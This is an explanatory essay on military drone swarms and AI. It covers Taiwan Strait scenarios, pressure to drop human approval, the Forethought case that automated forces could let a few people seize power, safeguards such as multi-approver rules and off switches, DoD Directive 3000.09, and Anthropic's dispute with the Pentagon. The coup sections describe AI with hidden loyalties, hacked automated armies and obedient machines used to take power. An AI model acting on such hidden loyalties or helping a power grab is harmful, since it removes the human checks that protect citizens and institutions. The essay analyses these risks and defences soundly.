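The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and many small attack drones can fly only ten or twenty kilometres. This helps Taiwan against an invasion, because its forces could use cheap drones against ships nearing the shore, while China would need larger drones for the crossing or ships to carry small ones. An invasion fleet also has a limited number of usable beaches and ports, so the defenders know roughly where to gather. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to gain time for a larger response.

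China could also use long-range drones to wear down Taiwan's air defences before any ship sailed, as Wang suggests, and replace its losses from factories on the mainland. Ukraine receives weapons and parts by road and rail, but a blockade could cut Taiwan off. Taiwan would then have to fight with the weapons it had stored, many of which China would be trying to destroy. American drones would have to be nearby already or come from far away, and the Congressional Research Service questions whether Replicator's systems have the range for the region.

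The size of Taiwan's stockpile seems decisive under Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. A small stock of drones and interceptors would leave gaps that China could exploit, while a large one could inflict extremely heavy losses on a landing force. In a long war, industrial capacity would favour China, which can keep producing after Taiwan's stores run out. Drones therefore probably strengthen Taiwan more against a quick invasion than against a long blockade, if it gets them before a war begins.

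Having each operator supervise many drones would make less difference to China in a war over Taiwan than in Ukraine, because the PLA has about two million active personnel and can train operators in peacetime. Taiwan has far fewer people, so software that lets one soldier supervise ten drones could be worth more to it, if it had enough drones.

Loose supervision is usually less dangerous at sea than in a city, but the strait is a busy shipping route, and China has practised moving troops on civilian ferries. A drone that recognises ships by shape could not tell a ferry full of soldiers from one taking families out of a war zone.

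### Why rivals might loosen supervision

The square law also gives commanders a reason to let drones attack without human approval. In the table, jamming leaves a country with 10,000 drones able to direct only 2,000 of them. If it lets all 10,000 attack without a link, its numbers rise fivefold and its strength 25-fold. If unsupervised drones are half as effective, the force is still 12.5 times as strong, or 2.5 times if strength rises only in proportion to numbers. A general who expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong incentive to have software for unsupervised attacks ready.

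That incentive grows if the rival seems to have such software already. Each government might prefer that both keep people in the loop, but neither wants to be the only one waiting for approvals. Neither can easily verify what the other does, since the difference may be one setting in a program, so an unproven claim can have much the same effect as a real capability. DroneXL presented January's Chinese broadcast as a warning to the Pentagon, and Hicks and Sherman recall that CCTV marked Replicator's first anniversary with a half-hour programme about the American "conspiracy".

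PLA writers already complain that approvals take too long, although they mean approvals between officers. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four articles published in the army's newspaper since July. One argues that forces in recent wars missed opportunities because they had to seek permission "level by level", and proposes that a front-line unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat. Another praises Ukraine's Delta software, which lets units strike without further permission if the target lies in their area and a superior has delegated the authority. It describes time as scarcer than firepower.

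In the most detailed of these articles, major operations stay under central command, and a Communist Party committee still oversees big decisions in every unit. If the Party is reluctant to trust junior officers, it might prefer software whose limits it can set in advance, or it might be just as reluctant to let a machine start shooting.

There are good replies to the racing argument. An army can add reviewers cheaply, as the figures for a 100-drone swarm showed, so dropping human approval makes sense mainly when the link fails. Unsupervised weapons may also be wasted on decoys or hit friendly ships. Commanders have their own reasons to want control over their forces, whatever the law requires. The American effort has so far focused on quantity. Only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion request is for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets machines work together.

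These replies are weaker in wartime. An army may promise that its drones will attack without human approval only when jamming cuts the link. That exception would cover most attacks against an opponent that jams everywhere from the first hour.

### Machine speed in a crisis

Altmann and Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that such weapons could also start a war that neither government wants. They imagine two hostile swarms close to each other during a crisis. Each has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. One swarm's software might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket's flame and fire. The other side's software would detect a real attack and fire back, and by the time officers understood what was happening, both sides would have losses to avenge.

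Two drones three kilometres apart, each flying towards the other at 50 metres a second, meet in 30 seconds. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen had twice as long and still made the wrong choice. Engineers cannot properly test such an encounter beforehand, because rivals do not let each other examine their software. Horowitz argues in *When speed kills* (2019) that a government cannot see how an opponent's machines are programmed, which makes it harder to judge what they will do or whether an attack was deliberate.

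The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a precedent. Automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9% in share prices within minutes, and prices then recovered quickly. Exchanges have since tightened the rules that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Nobody can suspend a battle in this way, and losses such as sunk ships are permanent.

Even a rare error becomes likely over enough encounters. If rival swarms met 20 times a day, and each encounter carried a one in 10,000 chance that either would fire by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over a year's 7,300 encounters would be slightly better than even. Whether such an attack led to war would depend on how people responded.

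Altmann and Sauer also worry that if swarms could find and destroy missile launchers or submarines, a nuclear state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early. This danger is more distant, since no one has demonstrated a swarm that can track submarines across an ocean, but a government might act on the fear before the capability exists.

One reply is that a lost drone is easier to ignore than a dead pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A clash between two swarms might likewise give leaders time to talk. The argument is much weaker if a swarm sinks a crewed ship by mistake.

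Another reply is that people start fights by mistake too, and software can be slower to shoot than a frightened sailor. Programmers can set a drone to retreat or to hold fire until it is hit. In January 2026, according to Morris and colleagues, Taiwan reported that a Chinese reconnaissance drone had briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, an island it controls in the South China Sea, and Taiwan responded with radio warnings. An automatic defence could also send radio warnings and leave the decision to shoot to a person.

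If the other side is really attacking, a rule against shooting first puts a force at a disadvantage, especially one with only a few valuable machines. A force with thousands of cheap ones can lose the first 50 and still fight. Large numbers could therefore make a crisis safer if commanders used them as a reason to wait, but they would make it more dangerous if each side believed a surprise attack could destroy the other's drones on the ground.

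## The argument that automated forces would let a few people seize power

A leader who wants to use force today needs thousands of people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. Several writers argue that machines will remove this obstacle. The cheap armed machines that China and the United States are buying for use against each other could also help someone take power at home, since even a drone too small to cross the Taiwan Strait can cross a capital city.

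### The steps of the argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society.
2. These people can refuse illegal or cruel orders, and a leader who expects them to refuse may never give the order.
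3. A machine that can do a soldier's job and obeys one person makes the soldier's cooperation unnecessary.
4. Leaders will have both a motive and an opportunity to obtain such machines. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and can present personal obedience as the normal chain of command.
5. One person or a very small group could therefore seize power without winning supporters, even in an established democracy.

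The first two steps rest on history, and the others are predictions about AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In one scenario, a country buys robot soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

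A few people could also seize power in other ways. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems that would show only during the coup. A group whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's could build a drone force before the government noticed. Hackers could take over an automated army, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such a cyberattack takes the weapons away from their owner and also gives the attacker control of them.

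Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that there are limits to how repressive today's autocrats can be, because they need people to carry out their orders and most people will refuse to do some things. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March he spoke of a single leader controlling 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and next about democracies that are competitive in AI, where tools that need so few operators could get around the safeguards that stop a government from turning its army on its own people. He still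 wants democracies to have these weapons because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have them.

Amodei's company sells AI to defence agencies, and The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused the company of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. That is a reason to check his claims, but the argument does not depend on his word, and at least its historical premise can be tested.

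### When soldiers refused, and when they obeyed

In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines for two decades, claimed victory in a rigged election. His defence minister and a senior general rebelled and took refuge in two military camps in Manila, and huge crowds gathered to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowd and turned back. Helicopter crews with orders to attack one of the camps landed inside it and changed sides. A marine colonel whose howitzers were aimed at the camp received repeated orders to fire and kept finding reasons to delay. Marcos fled the country on the fourth day.

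In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it with Alpha Group, an elite KGB commando unit, but Alpha's officers would not attack, and several army commanders also held back. The coup collapsed on its third day.

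In 1989 the Chinese government overcame a general's refusal to act against protesters. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, would not lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and a military court sent him to prison. On the night of 3 June his former troops and units from other regions shot their way into the city, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

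Soldiers' refusal to obey stopped leaders in Manila and Moscow, who had only days to act and could not find willing replacements in time. It did not stop Chinese leaders, who had about two weeks and many other units to call on. The premise therefore holds in a limited form, because soldiers often obey, but a ruler cannot be sure they will, and a few refusals can decide the outcome when time is short.

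Research on obedience also suggests that refusal is unusual. The blog post *Reforming military obedience* (2026) quotes a passage in which the legal scholar Ellen Nohle cites studies where ordinary people tended to obey even when they had no legal duty to. Soldiers who refuse may also have practical motives. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, hoping that everyone will believe it and act accordingly. On this account, the Philippine helicopter crews may have been judging who would win as well as what was right. Either motive can lead doubtful soldiers to desert a ruler, and a machine that obeys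 one person would have neither motive.

### Fifty operators instead of 10,000

Ten thousand drones need 10,000 pilots if each person flies one, but only 50 operators if each supervises 200, the number Chinese state television claimed one soldier could supervise. Needing fewer people would not help a ruler much if the operators were a random sample of the army. Suppose half of either group would refuse to attack a parliament. Whether 5,000 pilots or 25 operators refused, 5,000 drones would be grounded.

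But a ruler can hand-pick 50 people. Even if only 500 of the army's 10,000 trained operators would obey any order, a ruler who knew who they were could choose all 50 from that group.

| Drones per operator | Operators needed for all 10,000 drones | Drones that 500 loyal operators can fly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000, with 450 loyal operators to spare |

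If each operator controls one drone, the loyal operators control a twentieth of the force. If each controls 20, they control all of it, even though the army as a whole is no more willing to stage a coup. If each controls 200, the ruler can also limit the operators to relatives, old comrades or people with crimes to hide.

A small group also keeps secrets better. If each person who knows about the plan has a 1% chance of revealing it beforehand, the chance of a leak is about 40% with 50 people and more than 99% with 500.

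Limits on how many machines one person can supervise offer little protection against a few people seizing power. Checking targets carefully takes much more time than steering drones, and an operator who wants to terrify a crowd does not need to check them.

The example exaggerates the change in one respect, because plotters have never needed a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so the number of people needed would fall from perhaps 2,000 to 50. Hand-picked people can also refuse orders, as Alpha Group did in 1991. A ruler with 50 operators would have fewer people to worry about but would depend heavily on each one, unless the software could transfer a refuser's 200 drones to somebody else.

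### Approvers who can refuse and approvers who serve

Human supervision of weapons limits a ruler only if the supervisors might refuse. If a palace guard of 50 loyal operators approved every shot fired by 10,000 drones, there would be a human in the loop for every attack, but none of the operators would ever stop the ruler. Suppose instead that an air-defence network fires by itself once it is on, but three commanders, each answerable to a different institution, must agree to switch it on. Any of the three could prevent a ruler from misusing the network, even though nobody approves its individual shots.

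In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, but two officers in a missile control centre must act together to launch the missiles. This requirement is meant to stop one officer from launching without orders. Neither officer has formal power to overrule the president, although both could refuse to launch.

A person can act as a check only if they know what an order will lead to. According to one account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot crews readied their launchers without realising that the battery would then fire, so they had no chance to object. Ordinary armies also place many officers between the leader and the people with the weapons. The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* describes the officer corps as the real constitutional safeguard, because officers must refuse unlawful orders before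 they reach the ranks. A direct line from a president to 50 operators would bypass most of these officers.

### Mechanics and suppliers

Drones still need people to charge batteries, load warheads and repair damage. At Fort Campbell the batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so if the ground crews left, the 50 operators would soon have no drones they could fly.

However, the crews might not need to be large. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 drones are in the air at any time, each battery lasts 20 minutes, and changing one takes a minute. The 3,000 changes an hour would require 50 people at a time, or 150 across three shifts. Including the operators, the ruler would need about 200 trusted people to operate the drones and change their batteries. Loading and repairs would require more, but the total might still be much smaller than a few battalions. Ground crews also may not know what a flight is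 for until it is over.

Suppliers may be harder to replace. A supplier that objected to a coup could cut off a service the drones need, unless the ruler had chosen drones that work without a link. SpaceX's new speed restrictions disrupted Ukrainian crews in a similar way. A ruler who had stockpiled drones could take a capital without any factory's help, but would need workers, imported parts and money to hold a country for years. Davidson mentioned to Filan a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate.

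Forethought expects AI and robots to replace those workers too. It cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could fall below $1 with mass production. If robots and AI do replace them, strikes will be much less effective. Until then, mechanics and suppliers can do little to stop a coup in its first few days, but they can considerably constrain the new rulers over the following years.

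### Whether armies will automate so far

Commanders have good reasons not to build an army that could overthrow them, and Forethought accepts that armies will be cautious. But it expects competition with rivals to push them to automate anyway, and points out that automating part of the force could be enough for a few people to seize power.

Purchases so far support the prediction about competition better than the one about robots. The 10,000 drones in the example would be only 3% of the small drones the Pentagon plans to buy over two years. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that SpaceX was competing in a Pentagon contest to build swarms that respond to voice commands. But by most accounts Replicator fell short of its goal, and in Ukraine most attack drones still have a human pilot.

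Killing is also only part of what soldiers do in a coup. They arrest ministers, guard radio stations, search buildings and stand at crossroads for days. Today's drones cannot do most of these things, though they can threaten people who try. A small group with 10,000 armed drones could probably paralyse a capital in 2026, but it would then need people to govern the city, and those people could refuse.

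Nobody knows how long that will remain true. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) refers to a "large speculative literature" on how AI will transform war, which includes the coup argument. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He reached it by guessing that two necessary steps each had a chance of around 40%, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because both a president and a company could attempt a coup. The figure shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it does not measure the risk.

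### Mutinies and massacres

Disobedient soldiers have also done a great deal of harm. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in which military or other elites used or threatened force, and soldiers often broke their oaths to take part. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow before turning back. Automated forces that obeyed only the lawful government would not have joined those coups or Prigozhin's march.

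Soldiers also commit massacres without orders, out of anger or fear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the view that well-programmed weapons could apply the law of war more consistently than emotional people do, so banning them might lead to more innocent deaths. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy* replies that complex AI behaves unpredictably and that outsiders can hack or manipulate it, making an automated force harder to govern than well-trained soldiers.

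Even if automated forces worked perfectly, their benefit would depend on whom they obeyed. Perfect obedience would prevent massacres that soldiers start on their own, but it would make those that leaders order easier to carry out. It would also protect a president from the generals while leaving parliament and the courts with less protection from the president. That might be a reasonable trade-off for a country where officers keep overthrowing elected governments, but it looks worse for an established democracy, where military coups are already rare. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders gradually remove the limits on their own power.

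### Rival forces

Many rulers protect themselves by dividing their armed forces, so that a national guard can resist the army or the army can resist the police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. If each service had its own drones, whoever seized one service's drones would still face the others. A tenth of the drones would lose a straight fight against the other nine-tenths, which would be 81 times as strong under Lanchester's square law.

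Davidson doubts that such a fight would happen. He told Filan that 10% of an automated force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Some experts think human soldiers should also do nothing. Kori Schake, who leads foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, argued on the legal site Lawfare that "inertness" is the military's proper role when a president attacks the Constitution, because courts and legislatures are responsible for stopping him. Her advice makes sense if the president needs the military's active help. If he had a small automated force that did not need persuading, everyone else's inertness would help him.

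Automation could also strengthen rival forces. Human units hesitate in a coup because each waits to see what the others will do. A government could program a national guard's drones to defend parliament against any attacker, and they would keep defending it even if the plotters announced on the radio that they had won. But the services would have to be independent of one another. If they all bought software from one company, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could disable them all at once.

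### Orders that need several people

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to keep the existing hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general would need the cooperation of many officers to use them all. This keeps the old check almost intact, but gives up some of the reduction in personnel that makes swarms attractive.

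Alternatively, orders to a large force could require approval from several senior people, with more approvals for bigger decisions. Suppose each of five approvers has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 5% chance of being out of reach when a real attack comes. If these chances are independent, the number of approvals required has these effects.

| Rule | An illegal order passes | A lawful order stalls because approvers are out of reach |
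|---|---|---|
| One designated person approves | 20% | 5% |
| Any three of five approve | 6% | 0.1% |
| All five approve | 0.03% | 23% |

Requiring any three of the five is safer and more reliable than relying on one person. Requiring all five gives the best protection against a coup but could leave the country undefended almost a quarter of the time. A government could require three to respond to attacks from abroad and all five for any operation at home.

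These figures apply only if the approvers decide independently, and a ruler can prevent that by appointing all five. The rule therefore works best if parliament or the courts choose some of them and the ruler cannot dismiss them the way Chinese leaders dismissed General Xu. Approvers also need enough time and information, or they will decide as hastily as the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target.

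### Weapons that refuse unlawful orders

If a ruler no longer needs people to operate the weapons, engineers could try to build the ability to refuse orders into the machines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts, legislation and senior human overseers rather than simply follow orders. Anthropic has written something similar into *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its model Claude should behave. In a passage quoted by *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, the company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. The company acknowledges in it that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit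 it, and a military model could well be one of those.

Deciding what such a machine should refuse is difficult. A Lawfare essay says an order to launch a coup or shoot unarmed protesters is plainly illegal, but warns that officers who refuse whatever they think endangers democracy would be relying on subjective judgments. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Nohle, Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that existing law gives American soldiers no freedom to refuse some orders that break constitutional or international limits on going to war. A machine that followed the same rules would carry out those orders too.

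In Moscow, a law-abiding machine should have refused, because the plotters had no legal authority to remove Gorbachev. In Manila, Marcos was still formally president and the rebels were mutineers, so the machine might have fired on the camp unless its rules protected the crowd outside. In Beijing, the rulers who ordered the attack also controlled the law, so the machine might have obeyed. Filan raised a similar worry with Davidson, pointing out that the United States itself began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that machines loyal to the letter of the law could lock in too much. He suggested that the machines might predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, but conceded that the idea needs more work.

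Rulers could also deceive automated forces. A president could tell drones that terrorists have seized parliament, and supply false reports to match. Soldiers at the scene might recognise the members of parliament and talk to them. Ten thousand soldiers would also come to different conclusions, while 10,000 copies of one program would tend to make the same mistake. This uniformity would prevent a plotter from winning over part of the force if the program's decision was right, but it would also mean that no part of the force would hesitate if the decision was wrong.

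A ban on using autonomous weapons at home would avoid many of these judgments. Amodei proposes one that also covers the police. Forethought suggests more tentatively that such weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human troops to deal with any human insurrection. This rule would have kept autonomous weapons off the streets in all three historical cases, and outsiders could see at once when a ruler broke it. But the rule would need an exception for foreign invaders, and a ruler might exploit it by labeling protesters foreign agents. Whoever controls the software updates could also remove the rule.

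### Off switches and separate suppliers

Amodei would also let a court or a legal review panel hold an "off switch". Forethought recommends building it separately from the neural network that controls the weapon, so that it works even if the network's training has gone wrong. A switch that works by radio cannot stop a weapon with no antenna, such as the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. Engineers could instead make the weapons stop working unless several institutions renew a code. The renewal would have to be frequent, because a weekly code could give plotters several days of undisturbed use, and the Moscow coup lasted three days. But frequent renewal could let a foreign enemy disarm the country by cutting its communications.

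Using independent suppliers mainly guards against a company that builds a secret loyalty into its weapons. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's system could control a robot while another company's system could shut it down. If each company had a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other, the chance that both were would be 0.25%. The protection would be much weaker if both companies used the same AI to design their systems, so Forethought also wants the underlying AI to come from separate developers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* states more generally that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

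Using separate suppliers does little to stop a head of state whom all the weapons openly obey. The approvers and the ban on domestic use matter more against that danger, but a determined leader would try to remove both. Forethought concedes this, but argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some safeguards, that other powerful people who would lose out could resist, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A supplier can also write limits into its contract and refuse to remove them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Such a refusal makes an unelected company a check on the government.

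## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment and its dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a risk to national security. The Pentagon had issued its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive lets senior officials decide how much human supervision to require, so a supplier's contract could be stricter than government policy.

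### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva group's draft does, and calls one with a human on the loop "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as one model of tank. A swarm can therefore carry out 30 attacks on a formation after a single human decision and still count as semi-autonomous.

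Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase comes from the original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The Arms Control Association notes that the revision again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. There is a practical case for leaving it open, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs less human judgment for each shot than a drone over a city. A single formula would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. But the open wording also lets officials decide that a commander exercised enough judgment by launching the weapon.

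The directive does not require a human in the loop. Officials may approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch if its makers design it to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more instructions from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link would have to break off, since it cannot get instructions.

The directive does not limit units per operator either, but it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the system is doing. A reviewer could use that requirement to reject a swarm like the one at Fort Campbell, whose commander sometimes saw positions half a minute out of date, but another could accept it because the directive sets no numerical standard.

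An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change." Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. As far as public records show, it was still in force in early December 2026. It applies only to the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that no government-wide policy covers police or border forces. The directive would therefore not stop a president from giving autonomous weapons to a civilian agency.

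### The senior review

Autonomous weapons generally need approval twice, each time from three officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer) must all approve the weapon. Before the armed forces can use it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the research official.

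Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks. They may target equipment but not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting only equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disrupting electronics.

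These weapons still have to pass testing and legal review, but the second exemption covers a kind of weapon with a known danger. Patriot's automatic mode would qualify when a crew uses it against missiles, and in 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that they mistook for missiles.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver replaces six approvals with one, but the requirements for testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgment still apply. All the officials involved serve under the defence secretary and the president, and neither Congress nor a court takes part. The review therefore protects better against badly designed weapons than against deliberate misuse by a leader.

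### One swarm under the rule

Suppose the Army wants 100 attack drones that one operator can send to hunt rocket launchers. The review the drones need depends on how the operator chooses targets.

| How the swarm works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each launcher | Semi-autonomous | None |
| The operator selects one convoy of 12 launchers, and the drones divide them up | Semi-autonomous | None |
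| The operator marks an area, and the drones attack any launcher they find there | Autonomous | Before development and before use |
| The operator approves each launcher, but the drones choose for themselves if the link fails | Autonomous in one mode | Before development and before use |
| The drones ram other drones that attack a base, and the operator can stop them | Autonomous, operator-supervised and defensive | None |

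In the third version, the Army would first have to convince the reviewers that the design lets commanders exercise enough judgment, keeps the search within its limits and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. It would then test the swarm under realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. Before the Army used the drones in war, the reviewers would check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They would also want proof that engineers could quickly reprogram the drones if the swarm did something unintended.

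If the Army later added command vehicles to the list of targets, and that substantially changed what the officials had approved, both reviews would start again. Large changes in the algorithms, the mission, the surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures would also restart them. The rule does not list changes in the number of drones per operator. If the officials had approved one operator for every ten drones, the Army could arguably move to one for every hundred without a new review, unless the approval set a limit or the change required substantially different software.

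The first version does not need senior review, no matter how fast the operator works. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each launcher, as one Israeli officer did on each name, would still have selected the target, so the swarm would still be semi-autonomous. Lower-ranking officials would have to decide whether 20 seconds allowed an appropriate level of judgment. The fourth version, which selects targets itself when jammed, gets much closer scrutiny. That scrutiny is one of the directive's strengths, because an army under heavy jamming would use that mode often.

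### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. A language model with access to other software can carry out tasks without further instructions, so a military could use one to help direct weapons. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

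Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its terms, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be so grave. Anthropic argued that the law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

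The autonomous-warfare limit was fairly narrow and did not cover targeting support systems in which a person approves each strike. Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, but that such use would not have broken either limit.

Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government refused any restriction, citing national security. It did not say that it planned to do what Anthropic feared. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in AI weapons "that operate without human involvement." But involvement is a loose standard, since a commander who launches a drone and has no further contact with it has still been involved.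 Parnell was also describing present intentions, which a later secretary could change, while a contract would have bound the department until it expired.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later observed that declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk treated it as a danger, while using the Act treated it as essential to national security.

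Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even work unrelated to defence.

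The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour or disable it during a war, and complained that the company had become more hostile in the press. Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

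Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The complaint has some merit because no commander could accept having to call a supplier during a battle, although Anthropic was offering a way around its own ban. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

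### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had made his designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war. The war with Iran had begun the day after Trump's order.

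Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but found that it had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had not given Anthropic a proper hearing beforehand. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, which did not describe a supplier that openly stated its terms. The law also gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

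The evidence of a sabotage risk was weak. Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped arguing that it could. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before use, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Officials were also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which they would be unlikely to do if they really feared sabotage.

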